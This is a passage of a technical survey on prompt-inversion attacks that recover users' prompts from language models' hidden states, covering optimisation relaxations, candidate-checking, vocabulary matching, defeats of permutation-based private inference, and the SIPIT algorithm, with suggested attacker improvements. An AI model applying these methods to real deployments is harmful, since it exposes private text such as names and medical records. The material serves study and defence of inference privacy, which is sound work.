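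Fan and colleagues' check of their measure also gives little support to their position. They bypassed one component at a time and expected the attack to improve most when they removed a strong amplifier. Amplification and recovery would then correlate positively, but they report correlations from −0.59 to −0.81.

An experiment by Qu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many errors are near misses. They inverted 60 layers of Llama-65B with the unconstrained loop and recovered 38.5% of the tokens by taking the nearest token each time. They recovered 65.1% when they kept the unconstrained search but ran a short list of candidates through the model at each position. The list combined the ten nearest tokens with ten that a separate language model proposed from the preceding text. The optimised vector was therefore probably close enough to put the right token on the list, though not in first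 place, for up to 27% of all tokens. The true share is likely to be lower because the language model probably supplied some of the right tokens. For the remaining 35%, either the right token was not on the list or an earlier mistake had spoiled the comparison.

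## Keeping the search close to the vocabulary

In the basic loop, the unconstrained vectors can end up far from every real token. Three methods try to prevent this during the search. The first builds each vector as a mixture of token embeddings, the second penalises distance from the nearest token, and the third expresses the vector in different coordinates. On large models, the mixture fails almost completely and the other two work well. The published explanations of why the mixture fails and why the third method works both have gaps.

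### Mixing token embeddings with a softmax

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, introduced the mixture to recover the words of a sentence from a single pooled vector. At each position $i$, every token $k$ in the vocabulary gets a score $z_{ik}$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$v_i = \sum_{k \in V} s_{ik}\, E(k), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/\tau).$$

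Here $E(k)$ is the embedding of token $k$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score, and Song and Raghunathan set it to 0.05. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, and the answer consists of the highest-scoring token at each position.

A weighted average of embeddings always lies among them. In the toy model of the previous section, where $F(v)=v^2$ and tokens A, B and C have embeddings −2, 0.5 and 1.8, every mixture falls between −2 and 1.8. With an observed state of 4, the search therefore cannot reach the false solution $v=2$. But a search that gives the three tokens equal weight starts at $v=0.1$, where the loss falls as $v$ rises, so it shifts weight to C and ends near 1.8. The answer is still wrong, but the loss now stays above 0.57, which shows that the search has failed.

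The restriction is looser in a real model. Llama-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers per embedding, so many different weightings can produce the same vector, and the token with the most weight can differ between them.

Song and Raghunathan reached an F1 of 56.7% on a recurrent network and 35.6% on a three-layer transformer, but only 0.9% on 12-layer BERT. Larger models were no easier to invert. On Llama-7B, Qu and colleagues recovered 0.4% of the tokens in airline reviews from the states after four layers, and none after 8 or 16. Dong and colleagues recovered nothing from Llama-2 after layer 2, and on Llama-3 the output shared no tokens with the prompt even after layer 1.

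### Do vanishing gradients explain the failure?

Qu and colleagues blame the softmax for making the gradients too small. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector $v$ at one position. With the temperature set to 1, the chain rule gives the gradient for each score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = s_k\,(E(k)-v)\cdot g .$$

Suppose the embedding coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The product $(E(k)-v)\cdot g$ then typically has a size of about $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$ and rarely exceeds four times that. Since the weights $s_k$ add up to 1, the score gradients satisfy, with high probability,

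$$\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\right| \le 4\sigma\lVert g\rVert .$$

For Llama-7B, $\sigma$ is about 0.025 and $\lVert g\rVert$ is usually below 5. The total is then at most 0.5, or less than $2\times10^{-5}$ per score. Qu and colleagues measured most score gradients between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, but the gradient for $v$ itself did not vanish.

Whether such gradients stop the search depends on the optimiser, which Qu and colleagues do not name for this baseline. Their own method uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 for 2,000 steps. At those settings, a gradient of $10^{-4}$ moves a score by at most 0.02. Two tokens that started with equal scores would end with weights no more than about 4% apart, and the mixture would remain close to an average of the whole vocabulary. The bound is therefore a good explanation if the baseline also uses plain gradient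 descent.

It is a poor one under Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimiser so that multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves its steps unchanged. If $m$ is the running average of a coordinate's gradient and $q$ that of its square, both corrected for starting at zero, each step is

$$-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{q}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ by default. On the first step, a gradient of $10^{-5}$ moves the score by 99.9% of $\alpha$, and even a gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves it by 99%. Song and Raghunathan used Adam, and Dong and colleagues used its variant AdamW. In the latter's tests the loss levelled off at around $10^{-2}$, and changing the learning rate did not help. The bound also leaves out the temperature. A $\tau$ of 0.05 multiplies every score gradient by 20.

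Adam may create a different problem. Its first step moves almost every score up or down by the same amount, regardless of how much the token would help. If half of Llama-7B's vocabulary moves up together, the mixture is still a blend of some 16,000 tokens. Later, the weights can become too concentrated. At a temperature of 0.05, a token whose score is 2 higher than another's has $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, times the other's weight. Because each score's gradient is proportional to the token's own weight, the other tokens' gradients then fall far below $\epsilon$, where Adam no longer compensates for their small size. A wrong token that takes an early lead could keep it for the rest of the search.

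Song and Raghunathan also suggest that higher layers hold more abstract representations, so a search may find synonyms instead of the original words. Their results support a role for depth. The same softmax and optimiser recovered over half the words from the recurrent network, and accuracy in BERT dropped sharply at higher layers. But depth cannot explain a failure after the first layer of Llama-3. The softmax does not always make the search fail either, since a later method uses one successfully to find prompts from a model's outputs.

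### Penalising distance from the nearest token

Qu and colleagues went back to free vectors and added a penalty to the loss. They took the idea from image inversion, where a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels steers the search away from garbled pictures. For text, the ideal penalty would be the distance to the true embeddings:

$$\lVert F(v)-A\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v-E(x)\rVert^2 .$$

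The attacker cannot compute the second term, because $E(x)$ is what the attack is trying to find. But the true token at each position is somewhere in the vocabulary, so its embedding cannot be closer to $v_i$ than the nearest token's embedding is:

$$\lVert v_i-E(x_i)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \min_{t\in V}\lVert v_i-E(t)\rVert^2 .$$

Replacing the unknown distance with this lower bound gives an objective that the attacker can compute:

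$$\lVert F(v)-A\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\min_{t\in V}\lVert v_i-E(t)\rVert^2 .$$

At every step, the new term pulls each vector towards whichever token is currently nearest. Qu and colleagues also clip each coordinate to the range it takes across the vocabulary. (Their pseudocode adds the gradient where it should subtract it and swaps the two clipping limits, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the text.)

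They argue that if $v$ is close to the embeddings of some token sequence, then $F(v)$ is probably close to that sequence's hidden states. If $F(v)$ also matches $A$, the sequence should be similar to the true prompt. This works only if $v$ is close enough that $F$ barely changes over the remaining distance. In the toy model, 2 is only 0.2 from C, but the hidden state is 4 at 2 and 3.24 at C.

The toy model shows what the penalty can and cannot do. The loss becomes

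$$(v^2-4)^2+\lambda\min\{(v+2)^2,\,(v-0.5)^2,\,(v-1.8)^2\}.$$

For any positive $\lambda$, only $v=-2$ makes both terms zero, so A is now the only global minimum. A search that starts at 1 with small steps still cannot reach it. With $\lambda=0.1$, the search stops at about 1.999, where the loss is only 0.004, and projection returns C. With clipping, it stops at 1.8 and projection still returns C, but the attacker can tell from the loss of 0.58 that the token is wrong and try another start.

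Too large a penalty causes a different error. With $\lambda=20$, the search that starts at 1 moves towards B, the nearest token at that point, and stops at about 0.76. Both the hidden state and the token are wrong, because the penalty took effect before the observed state had much influence on the search.

Qu and colleagues saw the same pattern on Llama-65B, where token accuracy first rose and then fell as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01. They also suspect that a large $\lambda$ dominates the early steps and leaves the search in a poor local minimum. But their stated default for the experiments is 0.1, ten times the largest value in that test. This would be a bad setting if accuracy kept falling beyond 0.01, so it may be a misprint. Anyone using the method should tune $\lambda$ themselves.

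The penalty and clipping together raised token accuracy from 38.5% to 54.9% when the attack simply took the nearest token at the end. They add little computation. Comparing a vector of 8,192 numbers with 32,000 embeddings takes about 262 million multiplications, while a forward pass through 60 of Llama-65B's 80 layers takes nearly 50 billion per token.

### Token Basis Selection

Dong and colleagues developed Token Basis Selection for deep layers, where their unrestricted search, Embedding Recovery, broke down. For each position, the method optimises a vector of coordinates $z$ and computes the embedding from it:

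$$v=\varphi(zB),\qquad \varphi(u)=\frac{5}{\pi}\arctan(u).$$

The rows of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors from the singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix, $W=U\Delta V^\top$, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most and least. The method applies $\varphi$ to each number separately, which keeps it between −2.5 and 2.5. It projects by cosine similarity, as Embedding Recovery does.

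$B$ can be either the matrix of singular directions or its transpose, which is also orthogonal. Dong and colleagues call the transpose the unbiased basis because the embeddings spread more evenly over it. They used it by default, including for the following results on the 32-layer Llama-2, with the same short prompts as in the Embedding Recovery tests.

| Tap after layer | Exact match | F1 | Sentence similarity |
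|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.23% | 82.61% | 90.96 |
| 16 | 31.73% | 69.13% | 83.70 |
| 24 | 27.35% | 75.32% | 88.07 |
| 32 | 3.97% | 55.97% | 81.34 |

At layer 8, Token Basis Selection recovered about eight times as many prompts perfectly as Embedding Recovery, but its F1 was about 5 points lower. On the prompts it got wrong, its F1 averaged about 34 points below a perfect score, compared with 13 for Embedding Recovery.

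Accuracy does not fall steadily with depth, since F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. The output at layer 16 also contained more stray tokens from languages such as Russian and Korean. The search stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued to improve until about 30,000 at layer 24. A lower learning rate did not help at layer 16, and Dong and colleagues do not identify the cause.

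The method also works on long prompts. From layer 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, it recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.88%. If the recovered text is about as long as the original, about 540 tokens are wrong. Over the 25 longest prompts in the same medical collection, it averaged 96.7% with the best settings, which combined a learning rate of 0.0001 with cosine distance between hidden states. Cosine distance takes more memory than squared error.

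Other models gave quite different results. On long coding prompts, Dong and colleagues recovered 64% exactly from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder and 12.9% from the general-purpose Qwen2.5, but none from Llama-3. They suspect that the bias terms in Qwen's attention layers make its states easier to invert, but testing this would require training a model with and without them. At the same settings, the attack was also more accurate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 than on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, with an F1 of 88.3% against 78.5% on mental-health questions, but it took seven times as long and used ten times the memory. In one of the four runs whose loss curves they plotted, the search diverged and F1 was only 72.9%.

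### What the change of coordinates contributes

Dong and colleagues attribute the method's success to having fewer variables to optimise and keeping the gradients stable. The first reason holds only in comparison with the softmax mixture, which needs about 128,000 scores per position on Llama-3. Token Basis Selection needs 4,096 coordinates, the same number as a free embedding vector.

The second reason does not follow from the basis. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates a vector, possibly with a reflection, and leaves its length unchanged. Without the arctan, the gradient for $z$ would be just as long as the gradient $g$ for the embedding. Plain gradient descent would even take the same path in both sets of coordinates if it started from the same point, since

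$$(z-\eta\, gB^\top)B = zB-\eta g .$$

That leaves the arctan. The appendix to the paper derives its effect on the gradient, which amounts to multiplying each coordinate of $g$ by

$$\varphi'(u)=\frac{5}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+u^2}$$

before the rotation. This factor shrinks as $u$ grows, and Dong and colleagues credit it with stabilising deep models. But it is about 1.59 when $u$ is small, so near ordinary embeddings it makes the gradients larger, as the appendix itself notes. For the factor to bring Embedding Recovery's gradients of around $10^{12}$ down to about 1, $u$ would have to exceed a million, and every coordinate of $v$ would be pinned at its limit.

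The limit is very loose. It allows values up to 2.5, while a typical embedding coordinate in Llama-7B is around 0.025, so it can stop the search from diverging but does little to keep vectors near real tokens. In the toy model, with one dimension and $B=1$, it still allows the false solution at 2. The method's standard starting value of $1/d$ gives $z=1$ and $v=1.25$, and from there the search moves to 2 and returns C.

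The rotation can matter because Adam scales each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For a two-dimensional gradient of $(3,1)$, Adam's first step has size $\alpha$ along each axis, so it follows the direction $(1,1)$. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about $(2.83,-1.41)$. Adam still moves by $\alpha$ along each axis, but this step points along $(1,0)$ in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent follows $(3,1)$ in both cases.

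*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found this effect in transformers. Two models that initially computed the same function, with some of their attention weights expressed in rotated coordinates, began to differ at Adam's first step but continued to match under gradient descent. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the parameters, while some structured rotations preserved or improved its performance. Both papers concern training, but an attack that optimises its input with AdamW depends on the axes in the same way.

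Dong and colleagues compared the two bases using long prompts and the middle layer of Llama-3, and their results suggest that the effect can be large.

| Prompts | Learning rate | F1, unbiased basis | F1, singular basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0005 | 49.56% | 80.73% |
| Coding | 0.0001 | 76.22% | 73.90% |
| Mental health | 0.0005 | 78.53% | 94.99% |
| Mental health | 0.0001 | 90.63% | 93.27% |

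Both versions can reach the same embeddings and apply the same arctan, yet F1 differs by up to 31 points. At the lower learning rate the differences are small, and the one for coding prompts is about the size of the standard errors. AdamW's dependence on the axes is a likely cause, but the search also starts in a different place in each basis. Every coordinate of $z$ begins at $1/d$, so the two starting vectors are equally short but point in different directions. After normalisation, the direction can matter even for a very short vector.

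The starting point may also explain some of the gap between Token Basis Selection and Embedding Recovery, which starts at exactly zero. Llama's layers have no bias terms, so if every input vector is zero, every hidden state is zero too. Normalisation divides a vector by its typical coordinate size plus a tiny constant. At zero only the constant remains, so normalisation amplifies small changes several hundredfold. This happens in each layer, so the first gradient could be enormous. Token Basis Selection starts slightly away from zero, and after the first layer its hidden states should be large enough to avoid most of this amplification. GPT-2 has bias terms and adds position vectors, which would explain why Słowikowski and Majewski had no trouble starting from zeros.

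One huge gradient could keep AdamW's steps small long after the search has left zero. At the default settings, the running average of squared gradients decays by 0.1% per step, so the divisor computed from it takes about 4,600 steps to fall tenfold. A first gradient thousands of times larger than the later ones would slow the search for well over 10,000 of its 50,000 steps. Running Embedding Recovery from Token Basis Selection's starting point, without rotation or arctan, would test this explanation.

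## Turning an optimised vector into a token

Every relaxation ends with a list of vectors, and the attacker still has to choose a token for each one. This choice introduces its own errors. On Llama-65B, Qu and colleagues raised token accuracy from 54.9% to 88.4% by changing only how they chose the tokens.

### The nearest token

The default rule is nearest-neighbour projection, which picks the token whose input embedding is closest to the optimised vector $v_i$:

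$$\hat x_i = \arg\min_{t\in V} \lVert E(t)-v_i\rVert^2 .$$

Choosing the nearest token minimises distance in embedding space, but inversion aims to match hidden states, and the nearest token may not give the closest hidden state. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and the model computes $F(a,b)=(a,\,0.01b)$, so the second coordinate barely affects the hidden state. The true token has the embedding $(0,1)$ and the hidden state $(0,0.01)$, and another token has the embedding $(0.5,0)$. If the search stops at $(0,0)$, its hidden state is only 0.01 from the observed one, but the nearest token is the wrong one, at a distance of 0.5 rather than 1. Running both tokens through the model reveals the mistake, because the wrong token gives the state $(0.5,0)$ and the true token matches the observed state exactly.

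The measure of distance also affects the result. Qu and colleagues use Euclidean distance, while Dong and colleagues use cosine similarity. Słowikowski and Majewski compared cosine similarity, the dot product and the sum of absolute coordinate differences on GPT-2. They chose the last because it ranked the true token higher than the others did at the positions their method got wrong. All these measures compare only embeddings, so none can reflect what $F$ does to a difference between two tokens.

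### Checking tokens against the observed states

Qu and colleagues' alternative, activation calibration, works from left to right. With the first $j-1$ tokens fixed, it tries different tokens at position $j$ and keeps the one whose hidden state is closest to the observed state $A_j$:

$$\hat x_j=\arg\min_{t}\,\lVert F(E(\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_{j-1},t))_j-A_j\rVert^2 .$$

The subscript after the bracket selects the row for position $j$.

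They argue that this rule recovers the prompt perfectly if $t$ ranges over the whole vocabulary. Their proof splits the squared distance between all states up to position $j$ into one term per position. Because of causal attention, the first $j-1$ terms do not depend on $t$, so the token that minimises the last term also minimises the whole sum. At position 1 the true token has distance zero, so the rule picks it. With that token fixed, the true second token has distance zero at position 2, and so on to the end of the prompt.

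The last part of their argument assumes, without stating it, that different tokens after the same beginning produce different hidden states. Perfect recovery requires this because the true token must be the only one with a distance of zero. Their theorem about the sum does not guarantee it, since the theorem would hold even in a model that gave every token the same hidden state, where the rule could do no better than chance. Nikolaou and colleagues later showed that, for any fixed beginning, two different next tokens almost surely produce different states. The exception for repeated tokens in models with rotary embeddings does not apply here, because it concerns prompts of different lengths, such as "no" and "no no", and all the candidates at one position give prompts of the same length.

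Checking the whole vocabulary takes 32,000 runs per position on Llama-65B. Qu and colleagues call this intractable, which seems too strong for an attacker with no time limit. The attacker can cache the results for the beginning of the prompt while it stays fixed, so each check processes only one new token. The gradient search already makes 2,000 forward and backward passes over every position, roughly the work of 4,000 forward passes. On this estimate, checking every token would take about eight times as much computation as the search, or about 32 times as much for Llama-3, which has 128,000 tokens. Without caching, each check would reprocess the whole beginning, and the total computation would grow with the square of the prompt's length.

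### Ten near tokens and ten likely ones

Their full method, adaptive discretisation, applies the same check to a candidate set of at most 20 tokens per position:

1. Take the ten tokens nearest to the optimised vector.
2. Give the text recovered so far to a separate language model, Llama-7B, and add the ten tokens it considers most likely to come next.
3. Run each candidate through the layers before the tap, after the tokens already chosen.
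4. Keep the candidate whose hidden state is closest to the observed one, and move on to the next position.

Running 20 checks instead of 32,000 reduces the number by a factor of 1,600, and the 20 checks add only about 0.5% to the work of the gradient search. Llama-7B also has to run once per position, but it is much smaller than the model under attack. Its proposals can be used directly because it has the same vocabulary as Llama-65B. For a model with a different vocabulary, such as Meta's OPT-66B, the attacker would have to convert the proposals or use another language model.

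The two halves of the candidate set correct different errors. In the squaring model from earlier, tokens A, B, C and D are at −2, 0.5, 1.8 and −1.99, and the observed state is 4. If the search stops at −1.992, the nearest token is D and the second nearest is A. The check compares their states, 3.96 and 4, and correctly chooses A. If the search ends at the false solution 2, the two nearest tokens are C and B, so the check chooses C. A is the furthest of the four and is left out of the list of near tokens. But if the preceding text makes A likely, the language model may propose it, and A will pass the check because its state is exactly 4.

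A list of only three near tokens would have given the check a chance to correct Dong and colleagues' "boyfriend" error.

### Results on Llama-65B

Qu and colleagues used 150 airline reviews from the website Skytrax in their main experiment, which had four participants and 60 layers of Llama-65B to invert. They ran the search with and without their constraints (the nearest-token penalty and clipping), and tried each version with both ways of choosing tokens.

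| Search | Choice of token | Token accuracy | BLEU | Names and key terms recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nearest | 38.5% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Constrained | Nearest | 54.9% | 0.50 | 19.0% |
| Unconstrained | Adaptive | 65.1% | 0.57 | 26.7% |
| Constrained | Adaptive | 88.4% | 0.84 | 66.1% |

Adaptive discretisation helps more than the constraints do, but each makes the other more effective. The constraints remove 27% of the errors when the attacker takes the nearest token, and 67% when the attacker uses adaptive discretisation. When a vector ends closer to the right token, that token is more likely to be on the list, and fewer errors give the language model better text to work from.

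A name counts as recovered only if all its tokens are right, so the share of names recovered (66%) can be well below the token accuracy (88.4%). If each name had three tokens and errors were independent, the four token accuracies would give name recovery rates of 5.7%, 16.5%, 27.6% and 69.0%. These are close to the observed rates, so names in the reviews were probably not much harder to recover per token than the rest of the text. On medical records and human rights cases, token accuracy was only slightly higher than on the reviews, at 92.0% and 90.5%, but the attack recovered about 96% of the key terms, so these must have been easier to recover than the words around them.

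Earlier methods did far worse on the same reviews. The softmax mixture recovered 0.4% of the tokens. A trained inverter designed for sentence embeddings recovered 22.8%, and one designed for next-token probabilities recovered 14.8%. Neither inverter was designed for hidden states at every position, so these results do not show how well an inverter designed for that input would do.

The attack loses little accuracy as the number of layers to invert grows. Qu and colleagues varied the number of participants and the attacker's place among them, and found that token accuracy fell from 93.2% with 16 layers to 87.5% with 64, while the share of names recovered fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. In the standard four-participant setting, token accuracy was 92.8% on Llama-2-70B and 88.9% on OPT-66B.

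Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, tested the attack at a shallow depth on Mistral-7B and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. From the states after four layers, they recovered between 84.6% and 95.1% of the tokens, depending on the model and the type of text. This confirms that the method works, but the figures are lower than one would expect, since inverting four layers should be much easier than inverting 60. Perhaps their version was less well tuned. At this depth the nearest token is usually right, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, so using a candidate set can correct few errors.

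A candidate set also helps little when the vectors are far from the right tokens. In *PANOPTICON*, Thornton, Pritom and Gupta (2026) tried a simplified attack on the last-layer states of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, without the constrained search or the full adaptive discretisation. Their test prompts contained synthetic personal details such as names and employers. Nearest-token projection recovered 0.9% of the tokens in 500 prompts. In a run of 50 prompts, they also tried replacing each token with similar ones, and accuracy was still only 2.1%. The model, depth and prompts differed from those in Qu and colleagues' experiment, so the missing constraints may not explain the whole gap.

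### What the language model contributes

On the airline reviews, Qu and colleagues counted how often the true token appeared in each half of the candidate set. It was among the ten nearest tokens at 69.4% of positions, among Llama-7B's proposals at 30.2%, and in at least one of the two lists at 89.5%, so it was in both at about 10%.

| Where the true token appeared | Share of positions |
|---|---|
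| Only among the ten nearest tokens | 59.3% |
| Only among the language model's proposals | 20.1% |
| In both lists | 10.1% |
| In neither | 10.5% |

Llama-7B proposed the true token less than a third of the time, but its proposals included 66% of the true tokens missing from the nearest ten, compared with 15% of those already there. This is probably because many of the missing tokens were function words and punctuation, which are hard to tell apart by their embeddings but often predictable from the preceding text. For example, a language model has a good chance of guessing "and" after "the crew were warm".

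The proposals account for more of the improvement than the near tokens do. Taking the nearest token is right 54.9% of the time. A perfect choice among the ten nearest would be right 69.4% of the time, and adding the proposals raises that limit to 89.5%. The check picked the true token in 99.2% of the cases where the candidates included it, so almost all the remaining errors occur because the true token was never a candidate.

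Extending either list from ten tokens to 20 made almost no difference, so tokens missing from the nearest ten are usually missing from the next ten too, and may be far down the ranking. Słowikowski and Majewski go much further down on GPT-2, to as many as 10,000 candidates.

The language model also favours likely text. It will rarely propose a flight number or an unusual surname, so recovering such details depends mainly on the search. It may also propose a plausible word that was never in the prompt. The discrete check limits this, because a proposal wins only if its hidden state is closer to the observed one than any other candidate's. But the method always returns a candidate, however poor the best match is. When the true token is missing from the candidates, the method may return a fluent but wrong word, which a reader is less likely to notice than a fragment of another language.

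### Where the errors fall

Qu and colleagues print a review that begins "I was on JP650 the evening departure to Istanbul on 28th August". The attack returned "I on pp250: evening: "Istanbul'.8th August". The next sentence starts with "We was" instead of "It was", and the remaining roughly 100 words are all correct. An attacker would learn the destination, the month and the passenger's opinion of the flight, but would get the flight number and the day wrong. "We" is a fluent error, which a reader can detect only from the verb that follows.

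Their other example, a summary of a human rights case, follows a similar pattern. Its opening words, "Violation of Article", became "iunction and the". The rest contains only small errors, such as "or" for "of" and a missing full stop.

The method's design helps explain why errors are concentrated at the start. The first position has no preceding text to predict from, so the algorithm uses only the ten nearest tokens. At the next few positions, the language model has very little text to predict from, and some of it may be wrong. The search may not be the cause, since Słowikowski and Majewski found that the first token was the easiest to optimise on GPT-2. However, they optimise one position at a time, whereas Qu and colleagues optimise all positions together, so the comparison is only suggestive.

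The early errors have little effect on the recovery of later tokens. The observed states at every later position depend partly on the true opening words, so a check that starts from the wrong ones can no longer match exactly, but the true token usually remains the closest candidate. The errors also do not shift the later text, because the attacker knows the number of tokens and fills each position once.

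An attacker could probably correct most of these errors with a moderate amount of computation. If the observed states are unaltered and the text recovered so far is correct, the true token reproduces the next state almost exactly. So if even the best candidate's state clearly differs from the observed one, the true token is not in the candidate set. Qu and colleagues' algorithm computes the distance between these states but uses it only to rank the candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski accept the first candidate whose distance falls below a threshold.

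The attacker could use such a threshold to decide when to test the whole vocabulary. Doing so at 10.5% of positions would add an average of about 3,400 checks per position, slightly less work than the gradient search itself. Each correction would also keep the text accurate for the next check and the language model's next proposals.

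## Recovering one token at a time

Qu and colleagues check at most 20 tokens at each position and keep the best one, even when none of them fits. Token-by-token inversion instead keeps trying tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state, so a poor guess about which tokens to try first slows the search but rarely makes it less accurate.

### One small search per position

Let $\pi$ be the tokens recovered so far, and let $h(\pi,v)$ be the hidden state at the last position when token $v$ follows $\pi$. With causal attention, later tokens cannot affect the observed state $A_t$, so once $\pi$ is correct the attacker only has to find the token $v$ for which

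$$h(\pi,v)=A_t .$$

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b". If the tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, and each hidden state is its token's value plus 0.6 times the previous token's value, then the observed states are 1 and 2.6.

1. At position 1, the candidates a, b and c give the states 1, 2 and 3. Only a matches.
2. At position 2, the candidates "a a", "a b" and "a c" give 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. Only "a b" matches.

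This takes at most six checks, while there are nine possible prompts of two tokens.

### Vocabulary matching

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) turned this search into a practical attack in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, and also described it in their conference paper *Hidden No More*. The attack works as follows at each position.

1. A language model reads the text recovered so far and ranks the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next.
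2. The attack takes the tokens in that order and runs each one, after the recovered text, through the layers before the tap.
3. It adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates of the resulting state and the observed one.
4. It accepts the first token for which this distance is below a threshold $\epsilon$. If no token in the vocabulary passes, it chooses the one with the smallest distance.

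The threshold is necessary because the same prompt can give slightly different hidden states on two runs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Thomas and colleagues tuned the threshold $\epsilon$ for each layer on 50 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\epsilon$ rose from 0.6 after layer 1 to 156 after layer 26, which is equivalent to a rise from about 0.00015 to 0.04 per coordinate.

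With the vocabulary ranked, the attack tried about 100 tokens per position on average. Trying them in an arbitrary order would take an average of half the vocabulary, or 128,000 tokens for Google's Gemma-2. Caching the results for the text already recovered made the attack about another 20 times faster. Together, ranking and caching cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to around two minutes.

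The published algorithm for this attack stops at the first token under the threshold and scores the whole vocabulary only when no token passes. If it always scored every token, it could not average 100 tokens per position. Ritual's *Vocabulary Matching Attack on Large Language Models Hidden States*, the code released by the company behind the attack, also includes the threshold as a setting. Nikolaou and colleagues write that the attack must score every token in the vocabulary before committing to one, which does not match the published algorithm.

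Thomas and colleagues tested it on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using the attacked model itself to rank the candidates. It recovered every prompt exactly at all six layers tested in Gemma-2-2B and at layers 1 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, it recovered 99.9% of prompts exactly at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. If every prompt had 50 tokens, the three failures at layer 26 would amount to one first error per 17,000 positions or so. A smaller test on prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

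The rare failures happened mostly because the attack stopped searching too soon. When the text contained an unexpected newline or hyphen, or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high", the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one. If the wrong token's state fell within the threshold, the attack accepted it without trying the right one, whose state was usually closer. Searching the whole vocabulary every time would avoid this error, as would a tighter threshold. But a threshold tighter than the variation between runs would also reject the right token, and the attack would have to search the whole vocabulary anyway.

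### Shuffled hidden states

Some private inference schemes shuffle hidden states before a server sees them. A vector of 1,000 numbers can be shuffled into about $10^{2567}$ orders, but the attacker does not need to find the right one.

If the scheme shuffles the rows, the attacker no longer knows which state belongs to which position. But only one row depends on the first token alone, so the attacker compares each one-token candidate with every row and accepts the pair that matches. The attacker then sets that row aside and looks for a two-token candidate that matches one of the remaining rows, and so on. The extra comparisons add little computation, because the model still runs only once per candidate.

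If the scheme shuffles the numbers within each row, the attacker sorts both vectors before comparing them. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* (Pal, Choi and colleagues) gives the example of a candidate state (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and an observed state (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so they match. Sorting discards a lot of information, but a sorted list of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision can still take more than $2^{22{,}000}$ values, and the attacker only has to tell 128,000 tokens apart.

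The two techniques also work together. The table shows exact match at each layer for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using figures from Ritual.

| Model and what the scheme shuffles | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, rows | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemma, numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
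| Gemma, both | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Llama, rows | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, numbers | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Llama, both | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

At layers 21 and 26 of Gemma, the attack did slightly better against both shuffles combined than against shuffled numbers alone. The combination should have been the hardest to undo, because a candidate must differ from the wrong states at every position even after sorting. But Thomas and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each case on only 50 prompts, which could easily account for a difference of one percentage point.

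### SIPIT

SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues published five months later, has almost the same loop. It proposes a token, runs it after the recovered text and accepts it if

$$\lVert h(\pi,v)-A_t\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

If a token doesn't match, the method rules it out and proposes another. The main differences are a proof that stopping at the first match is safe and a new way of choosing which token to try next.

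Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two tokens produce after $\pi$. The proof shows that if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is less than $\Delta/2$, two tokens cannot both pass, because their states would then be less than $\Delta$ apart. The injectivity theorem makes $\Delta$ almost surely positive but gives no positive lower bound, and measuring $\Delta$ would require running the model on every token in the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or setting it from the hidden states of known prompts. The second option is close to what Thomas and colleagues did. In practice, both methods depend on a tolerance chosen by experience.

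To order the candidates, SIPIT borrows from continuous optimisation. It keeps a free vector $e$ for the current position and repeats these steps:

1. Take one gradient step on $e$ to reduce $\tfrac12\lVert h(\pi,e)-A_t\rVert^2$, where $h(\pi,e)$ is the state the model computes when $e$ stands in for the token's embedding.
2. Find the untried token whose embedding is nearest to $e$.
3. Run that token through the model and accept it if its state is within the tolerance.
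4. Otherwise cross it off and return to step 1.

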